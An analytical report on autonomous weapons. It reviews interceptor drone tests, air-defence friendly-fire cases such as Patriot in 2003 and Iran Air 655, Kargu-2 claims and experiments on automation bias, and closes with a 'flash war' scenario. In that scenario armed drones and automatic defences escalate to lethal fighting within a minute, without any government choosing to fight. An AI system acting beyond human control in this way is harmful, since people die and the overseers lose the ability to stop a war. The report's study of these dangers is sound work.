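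They therefore separated the two problems. A program fed the network a false detection, as if the camera had seen a drone at a chosen place in the empty sky. Once the aircraft could reach a stationary virtual target, the team made the target move, and only then returned to a real drone.

| Target | Attempts | Counted as interceptions | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, standing still | 6 | 5 | The aircraft turned away about 70 metres from the target |
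| Virtual, moving at 8 metres a second | 8 | 4 | Two misses by 3 to 8 metres; two attempts that the team broke off |
| Real drone, with a pilot trying to evade | 6 | 3 | One chase after a bird or another aircraft; two further failures |

Six attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. By a standard statistical method, three successes in six are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

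What counted as a success is also somewhat unclear. In the tests with a moving virtual target, the aircraft had to pass within three metres. For the three successful flights against the real drone, the researchers estimated the distances from video at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, so none would strictly have met that standard. However, both pilots took over at the last moment to avoid a collision, and in two of the flights the interceptor passed under the target and probably came closer than the measured frames show. The researchers could have determined the distances from the target's flight log, but it became corrupted 17 seconds after launch.

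Van Hamersveld and colleagues intend such interceptors for long-range attack drones like the Shahed, which Russia and Iran have used in large numbers. They give the Shahed's speed as more than 250 kilometres an hour and estimate that their own aircraft can reach about 40 metres a second (144 kilometres an hour), so it could not catch one from behind. The tests show that a network trained in simulation can steer a real aircraft towards an uncooperative target, but not that this aircraft could defend a city. The researchers did not fly the older guidance rules for comparison, so the network's advantage over proportional navigation has been shown only in simulation.

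In these flights, people chose the target drone. An operator pointed the interceptor at it and checked the camera picture to confirm that the software had found the drone. The operator then switched on the network, which set the interceptor's course, and the control sticks had no effect until someone switched the network off.

One of the failures shows that this division can be less clear than it sounds. In the first flight against the real drone, the software had marked a bird or another aircraft. The operators mistook the mark for their target, confirmed it and switched on the network, which then followed the wrong object. A person had formally selected the target, but had relied on the software's mistake to do so.

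The researchers suspect that in the fifth flight the detection software jumped between false detections before it settled on the real drone. The estimated distance started at 12 metres, rose to 54 and then fell to four. Nobody confirmed these changes, because the network was already flying. It could not distinguish the chosen drone from anything else the software marked, so a machine with authority only over the course could still have pursued something that no person had picked. Over an empty Dutch airfield this means a failed test, but an armed version in busy airspace would need some way to detect the change and break off.

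### A Swedish drone that chose a vehicle

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone ranked possible targets and attacked a vehicle, within limits that people had set. The drone therefore chose the particular target as well as its course.

Under the American directive, the drone would be semi-autonomous only if those limits picked out a specific group of vehicles, not just an area and a vehicle type. Either way, the test shows that people have flown a vehicle-hunting drone, which can sound hypothetical.

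A test of this kind gives better evidence that a drone can choose a target than that it chooses well, because one successful strike can't establish an error rate. The organisers can also control which vehicles are present and make sure that none carries civilians, so a mistaken ranking only wastes a drone. To learn how often the ranking would go wrong in a war, they would have to include vehicles that the drone should leave alone, such as farm lorries and ambulances, and repeat the attack many times in different weather and from different angles.

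To measure success in this test, designers also have to agree on the right order of targets. They didn't have to do this for the Delft flights and the X-62, where the programs only steered and success could be measured in metres. A commander might prefer the most dangerous vehicle, the easiest one to hit or the one farthest from any houses, and each preference could produce a different ranking from the same picture.

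### Company demonstrations and the search for AI

Company announcements are a different kind of evidence from tests with published data. The drone company Powerus, for example, has promoted an interceptor. A company's claims about such a weapon may be true, but the company chooses which flights to publicise and usually has a reason to leave out the others.

The effect of this choice can be large. Suppose that an interceptor hits its target only once in every ten attempts. The chance that 20 attempts produce at least one hit is:

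1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

So a company with a rather poor interceptor would have an 88 per cent chance of obtaining at least one good video. The video would be genuine but would mislead anyone who took it as typical. Nobody would have known about the bird if the Delft researchers had released only their sixth flight against the real drone, in which the interceptor banked through 130 degrees and kept its target in sight.

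Practitioners also distrust demonstrations because organisers can remove the difficult parts without faking anything. The Delft team's problems suggest that organisers can fly the interceptor against a clear sky, approach from an angle at which the target is easy to see, begin only after the software has found the target, and have it follow a route they know in advance. These choices are reasonable in early testing, and the Delft researchers openly made some of them. But it is misleading to advertise the results as combat performance, because in combat the opponent picks the route and nobody has aimed the interceptor beforehand.

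The same caution applies to a company's use of "autonomous". A film of the last ten seconds of flight could look the same whether an operator locked the interceptor on to the target or the interceptor selected the target itself. To tell which happened, a buyer would have to know what the operator did before the film began.

In 2026 the Pentagon looked for AI to identify missile threats. The search shows that it wanted this capability, and perhaps that it was dissatisfied with what it had, but not that anyone could supply it. Such a program would affect the choice of target, not the interceptor's course. Its output would only be advice if a crew read it and then decided whether to fire, but in an air-defence system in automatic mode it would help determine what the interceptor attacks.

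## The record of automated weapons in combat

Computers have classified targets for air-defence crews since the 1980s, and no other part of warfare has a longer record of machines helping to decide quickly what to attack. In the best-documented accidents, people fired after accepting a wrong label from a computer, or after misreading data that the computer had recorded correctly. There is much less evidence about weapons said to have selected targets without anyone's approval.

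### A British Tornado, March 2003

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both men on board. The aircraft was the second of two returning to their base in Kuwait at night, and had just begun its descent, a little below 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why the battery fired.

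Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, partly because of its flight profile. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The computer also took account of whether an object answered an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which the Tornado did not. The inquiry concluded that the jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments did not show.

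The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. They queried the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

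The British inquiry listed several contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training, the faulty transponder and the route the aircraft had been given. Another was "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which refers to the battery's limited communications rather than to a machine choosing targets. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft. US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found the crew had followed existing procedures.

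Automation made the loss of the Tornado much more likely, because it gave a specific and frightening label to an aircraft that was making an ordinary descent and had not sent a transponder reply. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* overstates its role in arguing that automation, and the speed of automated action, was probably enough by itself to cause the loss, though other systems might have prevented it. The British inquiry found that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted transponder would have prevented both the classification and the launch, and it describes people making the decision to fire.

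### A US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events, drawing on Central Command's summary.

One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The reports reinforced each other, and the summary describes the operators as "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. The command centre ordered two interceptors to be launched. White radioed that two missiles were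 tracking him and turned hard, but one hit him within five or six seconds, according to SOFREP's *Aviation History*.

The published summary does not give the time available for the decision or explain how anyone mistook a plane for a much faster missile. It does show why agreement between sensors can mislead. If two batteries each mistook one jet in 1,000 for a missile, and their errors were independent, both would mistake the same jet about once in a million flights. But if a jet's track causes Patriot's software to misclassify it, a second Patriot is likely to make the same mistake, so its report adds almost no evidence. The operators treated the second report as confirmation, and nothing in the summary suggests they could tell whether it was.

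The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both losses and a third incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three general failings. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units shared too little information. Patriot also ran largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The board recommended giving operators more control.

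### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and weapons control. Aegis had recorded the aircraft's movements correctly, unlike the Patriot computers in 2003.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the event from the ship's data tapes. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. The flight was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable. An operator saw a military identification code and announced an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. Aegis had registered only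 a civilian-type code for the aircraft. The operator's equipment had a range setting that he had to move by hand to follow a target. The reviewers thought it plausible that he had left it on the airport and picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground.

The crew did not correct the label. The ship sent repeated warnings, and the airliner did not answer. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. In the last half-minute or so before he decided to fire, Rogers was told that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing.

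| Moment | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles away | About 10,000 feet, climbing | One operator recalled that it had begun to descend |
| 15 nautical miles away | About 11,000 feet, climbing | Another recalled 7,700 feet |
| Missile launch, 10 nautical miles away | 12,950 feet, climbing, at 385 knots | Several recalled 6,000 to 8,000 feet; one recalled 445 knots |

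Two Navy medical specialists suggested an explanation they called "scenario fulfilment". Once the man who reported the descent was sure he was tracking an F-14 on an attack run, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. By the end he was shouting. The officer who passed his reports to the captain did not look at the small read-out directly in front of him, which showed the correct altitude.

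The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 during the flight and reused the old number for an American aircraft that was approaching a carrier to land (Bode and Watts, 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*). Anyone who called up 4474 would have got data for the wrong plane. The ship's log shows that one operator did so for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch, when the American plane was flying at 448 knots. A crew member remembered a speed of 445 knots for the airliner. The similarity suggests that "human error" is an incomplete explanation, though it does not prove that the false readings came from the American plane.

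The official reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the officer who passed it on. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He had the censure withdrawn.

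Crowe's point also limits what this case can show about machines. Aegis measured altitude correctly, but its makers had never advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. If the Vincennes had been set to fire automatically at unidentified aircraft that flew towards it and ignored warnings, it might have shot down the airliner even if nobody had misread the data.

The case also shows that first reports can be wrong. Crowe initially told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, the crew's version might have been accepted.

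### What the crews had left to do

To find a pattern behind such accidents, Bode and Watts catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems from around the world and studied several failures in detail. They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. A person is still present and may press the button, but often lacks the time, information or understanding to make a real decision.

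Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir, have a reported response time of about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. A supervisor would have to notice the target, identify it and stop the attack within that time. In practice, the crew makes its main decision earlier, when it switches on automatic mode.

Patriot crews had longer than that in 2003, and Bode and Watts emphasize what the crew knew more in that case. The US Army had become so confident in Patriot's automation that it reduced training and staffed crews with less experienced people. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision to fire on the Tornado. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist whom Bode and Watts quote, argues that automation moved operators from controlling the weapon to monitoring it, which is in some ways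 a harder job. Little happens for long periods, and then the operator may have to spot a rare computer error without much practice at doing the computer's work. Psychologists call the tendency to accept the machine's answer in such conditions automation bias.

Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley complains that an army can meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

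Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and acknowledge that they could not observe the systems or see the rules under which crews use them. The brochures list how fast a system can respond, but they don't show how often crews let it respond that fast. Bode and Watts also chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show how human control fails but can't be used to estimate how frequently it does.

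Their explanation also fits almost any outcome. The Patriot crews trusted their computer too much, and the Vincennes crew paid too little attention to theirs. Bode and Watts attribute both to the complexity of the interaction between people and machines. That may be true, but the remedies differ, because telling crews to question the display more might have saved the Tornado and would have done nothing for Flight 655. (In one passage they write that Aegis correctly showed the airliner descending. This is a slip, since elsewhere they state, as the investigation found, that it was ascending.)

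The destruction of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020 fits their account better. An Iranian crew operating a Russian-made Tor system mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. Iranian commanders had told air-defence units to expect cruise missiles. According to the Iranian account, the operator could not get through to request authorisation and had about ten seconds to decide. Officials blamed human error, but nobody outside Iran seems to know whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual mode is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them.

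*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes much earlier, in how armed forces buy and develop software. If developers hear from operators only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and crews end up with confusing displays and hidden faults. One of its examples is a Patriot that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991. The General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes, traced that failure to a tiny timing error that had grown to about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous operation. The computer searched the wrong part of the sky for the Scud, and 28 American soldiers died. Operators could not have caught the error by being more sceptical of the screen, because it showed no target.

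### The case for automatic defence

In May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for about an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage it. The Stark carried a Phalanx, an automatic gun meant to stop such missiles, but it was on standby and never fired. American captains in the Gulf the following year knew about the attack, and the Vincennes investigation lists it among the influences on Rogers.

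For some attacks there is no realistic human alternative. A missile skimming the sea at 900 metres a second, first detected 15 kilometres away, arrives in:

15,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 17 seconds

The gun also needs time to aim and fire, and it has to hit the missile far enough away that the debris does not strike the ship. If a person takes ten seconds to decide, the gun may fire too late. "More human control" here means either deciding in advance when the gun may fire by itself or leaving the ship undefended.

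The Defense Science Board criticised the shootdowns, but in the same report it called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. The board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all nine. The board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

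However, official success rates deserve some suspicion. After the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot was officially said to have destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation put the share below 9 per cent, as Bode and Watts report. The gap was partly due to counting an interception whenever a Patriot exploded near a Scud, even if it didn't destroy it. The 2003 figures are more credible because the board counted a success only when enough other sensors had observed the engagement.

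Restoring human control has drawbacks too. After the two shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the air force before each engagement. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile could arrive before the crew received permission. The rule probably protected friendly aircraft, but it would have been a bad one if Iraq had still been firing many missiles.

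People also make such mistakes when they make the decision themselves. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One hit and the crew ejected, while the other missed. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The US Navy blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had Aegis, as the Vincennes did, and its captain still misunderstood the situation despite 36 years of improvements to the system.

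### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In all these air-defence cases, people either made the final decision or had set up a fixed defence to protect a particular place. A weapon that searches for people or vehicles is different, and the most famous alleged example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition.

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones had pursued retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar during fighting the year before. The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon used there. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords committee quotes the report's central passage, which says the weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The panel called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Many news reports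 went further and described the attack as the first time a robot had hunted and killed people on its own.

The panel's words do not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in combat. A munition that can attack without a data link may still have had one, with an operator who chose the target on a screen. Even if the link was cut, the operator could have locked the drone on to a vehicle first. The word "find" does suggest that the Kargu-2 could look for its own target, but it describes a capability, not a particular attack. The passage does not identify any strike in which the drone selected a target, or anyone killed in one. The manufacturer, STM, disputes the claim, though it has an obvious interest in doing so.

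Wreckage can show what kind of camera and processor a drone carried, and perhaps what software was installed, but it usually cannot show whether somebody tapped a screen a few seconds before impact. Watts, who has catalogued loitering munitions and air defences, writes that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in a strike. The best evidence would be the operator's records, which armies have little reason to release.

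The Geneva description depends on what a weapon can do, so the Kargu-2 could count as autonomous whether or not anyone let it choose its own targets in Libya. The panel may therefore have been right to call it autonomous, even if the headlines were wrong about what happened there.

### AI guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, attack drones more commonly use AI for a narrower task called terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last part of its flight. A pilot usually flies a small drone by watching its camera over a radio link. The link often fails near the target, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone tracks the vehicle's image and steers the rest of the way, even if the link is lost. Because the pilot selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under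 the American directive.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If the true figures were 15 and 75 per cent, a hit would take an average of 1.3 drones instead of nearly seven. Such rates generally come from makers, or from units that want more of the equipment, so they should count as claims by interested parties until someone publishes the record of attempts behind them.

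The hit rate depends on which flights are counted. A maker could count only flights in which the pilot had already found a vehicle and locked on. If half of all drones crash, get jammed or find nothing before that point, a 75 per cent hit rate after lock-on becomes 37.5 per cent of launches. That would still be a large improvement on 15 per cent, if the 15 per cent was counted from launch. Pilots may also save the expensive drones for clear weather and easy targets, which would raise the hit rate even if the software made no difference.

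Terminal guidance plausibly helps, because it addresses a known cause of failure and both sides keep developing it. It is harder to judge how often it goes wrong, and hit rates don't record what a weapon strikes when it misses its target. In the Dutch tests, tracking software switched to following a bird or another aircraft, and a drone over a Ukrainian road could likewise switch from a lorry carrying ammunition to one carrying civilians.

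The evidence from 2025 and 2026 for drones that select their own targets is even weaker. Operators chose the final groups of targets in Operation Spiderweb, and the destroyed bombers do not show how many drones lost their radio link and finished the attack using software alone. It is also unclear whether Russia's V2U attacks targets without an operator. Some drones in this war may well have selected a target without approval, but no published record yet documents a particular case well enough to show what the person did and what the machine did.

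### The school in Minab

The deadliest recent case that people connect with military AI may not have involved an autonomous weapon. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article of November 2026, reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

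These reports concern how people and software drew up the list of targets, not a missile that chose a school in flight. A weapon with no AI on board could have flown to the same coordinates. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not have applied, even if the reports of over-reliance are accurate.

### What case records leave out

Investigators open a file when something goes wrong, which makes failure rates hard to calculate. Patriot's two shootdowns in 2003 were 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that the US Army itself called unacceptable. They were also 2 in about 41,000 friendly flights:

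2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent

Both figures are correct, but the 18 per cent is high largely because Iraq fired so few missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The figure based on flights is also flawed, because many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several batteries. To estimate how often the computer was wrong, an analyst would need to know how many aircraft it examined and how many it misclassified, including those nobody fired at.

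Crews sometimes hold their fire. A reporter who spent time with Patriot batteries in 2003, quoted by Bode and Watts, described screens that showed incoming missiles where none existed, and operators wondering whether to believe them. If a crew waits twenty seconds and the symbol changes, there may be no inquiry and no public record of the computer's mistake or the crew's good judgement. A navy may also keep quiet about an attack that its automatic guns stopped, to avoid showing an enemy how close the missile got. These gaps in the public record could make automation look better or worse than it is.

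The hardest question is what people would have done without the machine. The Vincennes case comes unusually close to a comparison, because another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was nearby. The Sides did not have Aegis, but it received data from the Vincennes over a radio link. Its captain noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Some of his crew had identified it as a civilian flight, and people in the ship's control room were shouting about a commercial aircraft.

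The crew of the Sides had simpler equipment, but their decision is hard to compare with Rogers's because the two ships were in different situations. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying straight at it. Its captain also knew of no earlier behaviour by Iranian aircraft that made this one look like an attack. Each captain might have decided differently in the other's position.

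## Experiments on human supervision and escalation

Researchers have tested whether a human supervisor will catch a machine's mistakes by giving many people the same decision and changing one thing at a time. Real accidents seldom allow such a fair comparison between crews. It is harder to test whether faster weapons make war more likely or more difficult to stop, and most of the support for that claim still comes from argument.

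### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, a simplified version of an air-defence operator's job. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

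Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted them about half the time, so they followed it in at most 46 per cent of disagreements.

How readily participants deferred to the AI depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this account, beginners trust AI because they have learned a little about it but don't yet see its limits.

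The curve shows who follows an AI's advice, but it is weaker evidence of who relies on it too much, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take the advice of a well-tested program.

### Tests with military participants

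In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent.

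Those percentages seem low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Military education may explain these differences, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and knew more about AI.

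Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. This tendency to reject a reliable program is called algorithm aversion. Their numbers cast doubt on the conclusion. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such rounds is:

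236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The published count of 516 therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

In a larger study with a more realistic task, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026),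 Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns against relying too much on a single study.

The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But comparing approval rates shows only which source people trust more. Officers who trust an AI a little less than a colleague may still approve too many bad targets from both. Extra detail that makes people more willing to follow the AI improves their decisions only if the AI is right.

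The finding also seems to conflict with reports from Gaza that operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, suggested instead that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

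### Whether people can check for themselves

In an Australian experiment, people neither trusted the AI too much nor made good use of it. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 short films in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and could click a mouse to shoot. Some films had labels imitating those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the right decision, whether the labels were correct or not.

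The trainees needed help in some of the films. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper version of one series, trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people with cameras, and correct labels did not measurably reduce this. Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, so they may have ignored them. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

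Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the opposite in two experiments with 558 people, none of them recruited for military expertise. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot programmed to admit that it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

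When the robot disagreed, participants in the first experiment reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, they reversed it 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. They then decided whether to fire a simulated missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

These results may differ because the Australians could look at the stranger, while the people in the robot experiments had only a faint memory to check the robot's answer against. Participants in the robot experiments who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start, at 66 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 49 for those who changed it. An air-defence operator is usually closer to their situation than to the Australians', because a radar screen shows a symbol and some numbers instead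 of the aircraft itself. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation, but it fits the case of the Patriot crew that accepted a false label in 2003.

The volunteers did not believe that a missile might kill them if they doubted the screen. Fear of being killed could make a real crew quicker to accept a warning, while fear of shooting down an airliner could make it slower. Most of the experiments tested only whether people follow bad advice. Supervisors can also overlook a danger that the machine never reported, and experience does not always prevent this. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more of these errors than inexperienced ones.

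### The supervisor's ten seconds

Even a sceptical supervisor needs time to act on a doubt. Suppose a radar detects a missile 40 kilometres away, flying towards it at 1 kilometre a second. The interceptor also averages 1 kilometre a second and has to meet the missile at least 10 kilometres out. The computer and launcher need a total of ten seconds to track the missile, identify it and prepare to fire. These numbers are made up for illustration.

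The missile reaches the 10-kilometre point after 30 seconds. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, and the machines have used another 10:

30 − 10 − 10 = 10 seconds

In these ten seconds the supervisor has to notice the alert, read it, decide and press a button. If noticing takes three seconds and pressing takes one, six remain for reading and deciding. That is enough to reread the screen, but probably too little to call a neighbouring unit and wait for an answer. The screen mostly shows what the computer has already concluded, so rereading it adds little independent evidence. The supervisor has no basis for a veto without an earlier reason for doubt, such as a friendly flight due at that moment.

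| Change to the example | Time left for the supervisor |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 seconds |
| The radar detects the missile at 60 kilometres | 30 seconds |
| The missile manoeuvres, and the computer needs 5 more seconds to identify it | 5 seconds |
| The missile flies twice as fast | None; the interceptor would already be 5 seconds too late |

Detecting the missile earlier helps far more than a quicker supervisor could. If the supervisor doesn't act in time, the outcome depends on the system's default. A system that needs approval for each launch won't fire, so the missile gets through, while one that fires unless a person vetoes the launch will fire even if the object is an airliner.

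A large number of targets, like a fast missile, can leave a supervisor too little time to make a decision. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. A single reviewer would have more than three days for each target in the first case and 12 minutes in the second, assuming a ten-hour day. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the same danger in the air, where a pilot who rapidly receives a list of targets from a drone might fail to notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

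### How machines could escalate a crisis

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drones and automatic defences. One side's drone turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat. Software on an enemy ship classifies the turn as the start of an attack and shoots the drone down. The drones flying with it detect the launch, and since their rules allow them to fire on whatever has attacked them, they hit the ship and kill some of its crew. All this takes about a minute. Neither government chose to fight, but each hears from its own navy that the other side attacked and has to decide whether to retaliate.

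This kind of event is called a "flash war", one of the dangers discussed in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The name recalls the sudden market crashes that can occur when trading programs react to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two hostile navies have no shared authority that could halt their weapons. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, describes a more general version, in which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. American writers have called this "hyperwar" and Chinese scholars a battlefield "singularity". CNAS warns that people might lose control of escalation and find the war harder to end. One reason is that a commander may recognise restraint when a ship slows down or turns away, while a program would need a rule to do so.

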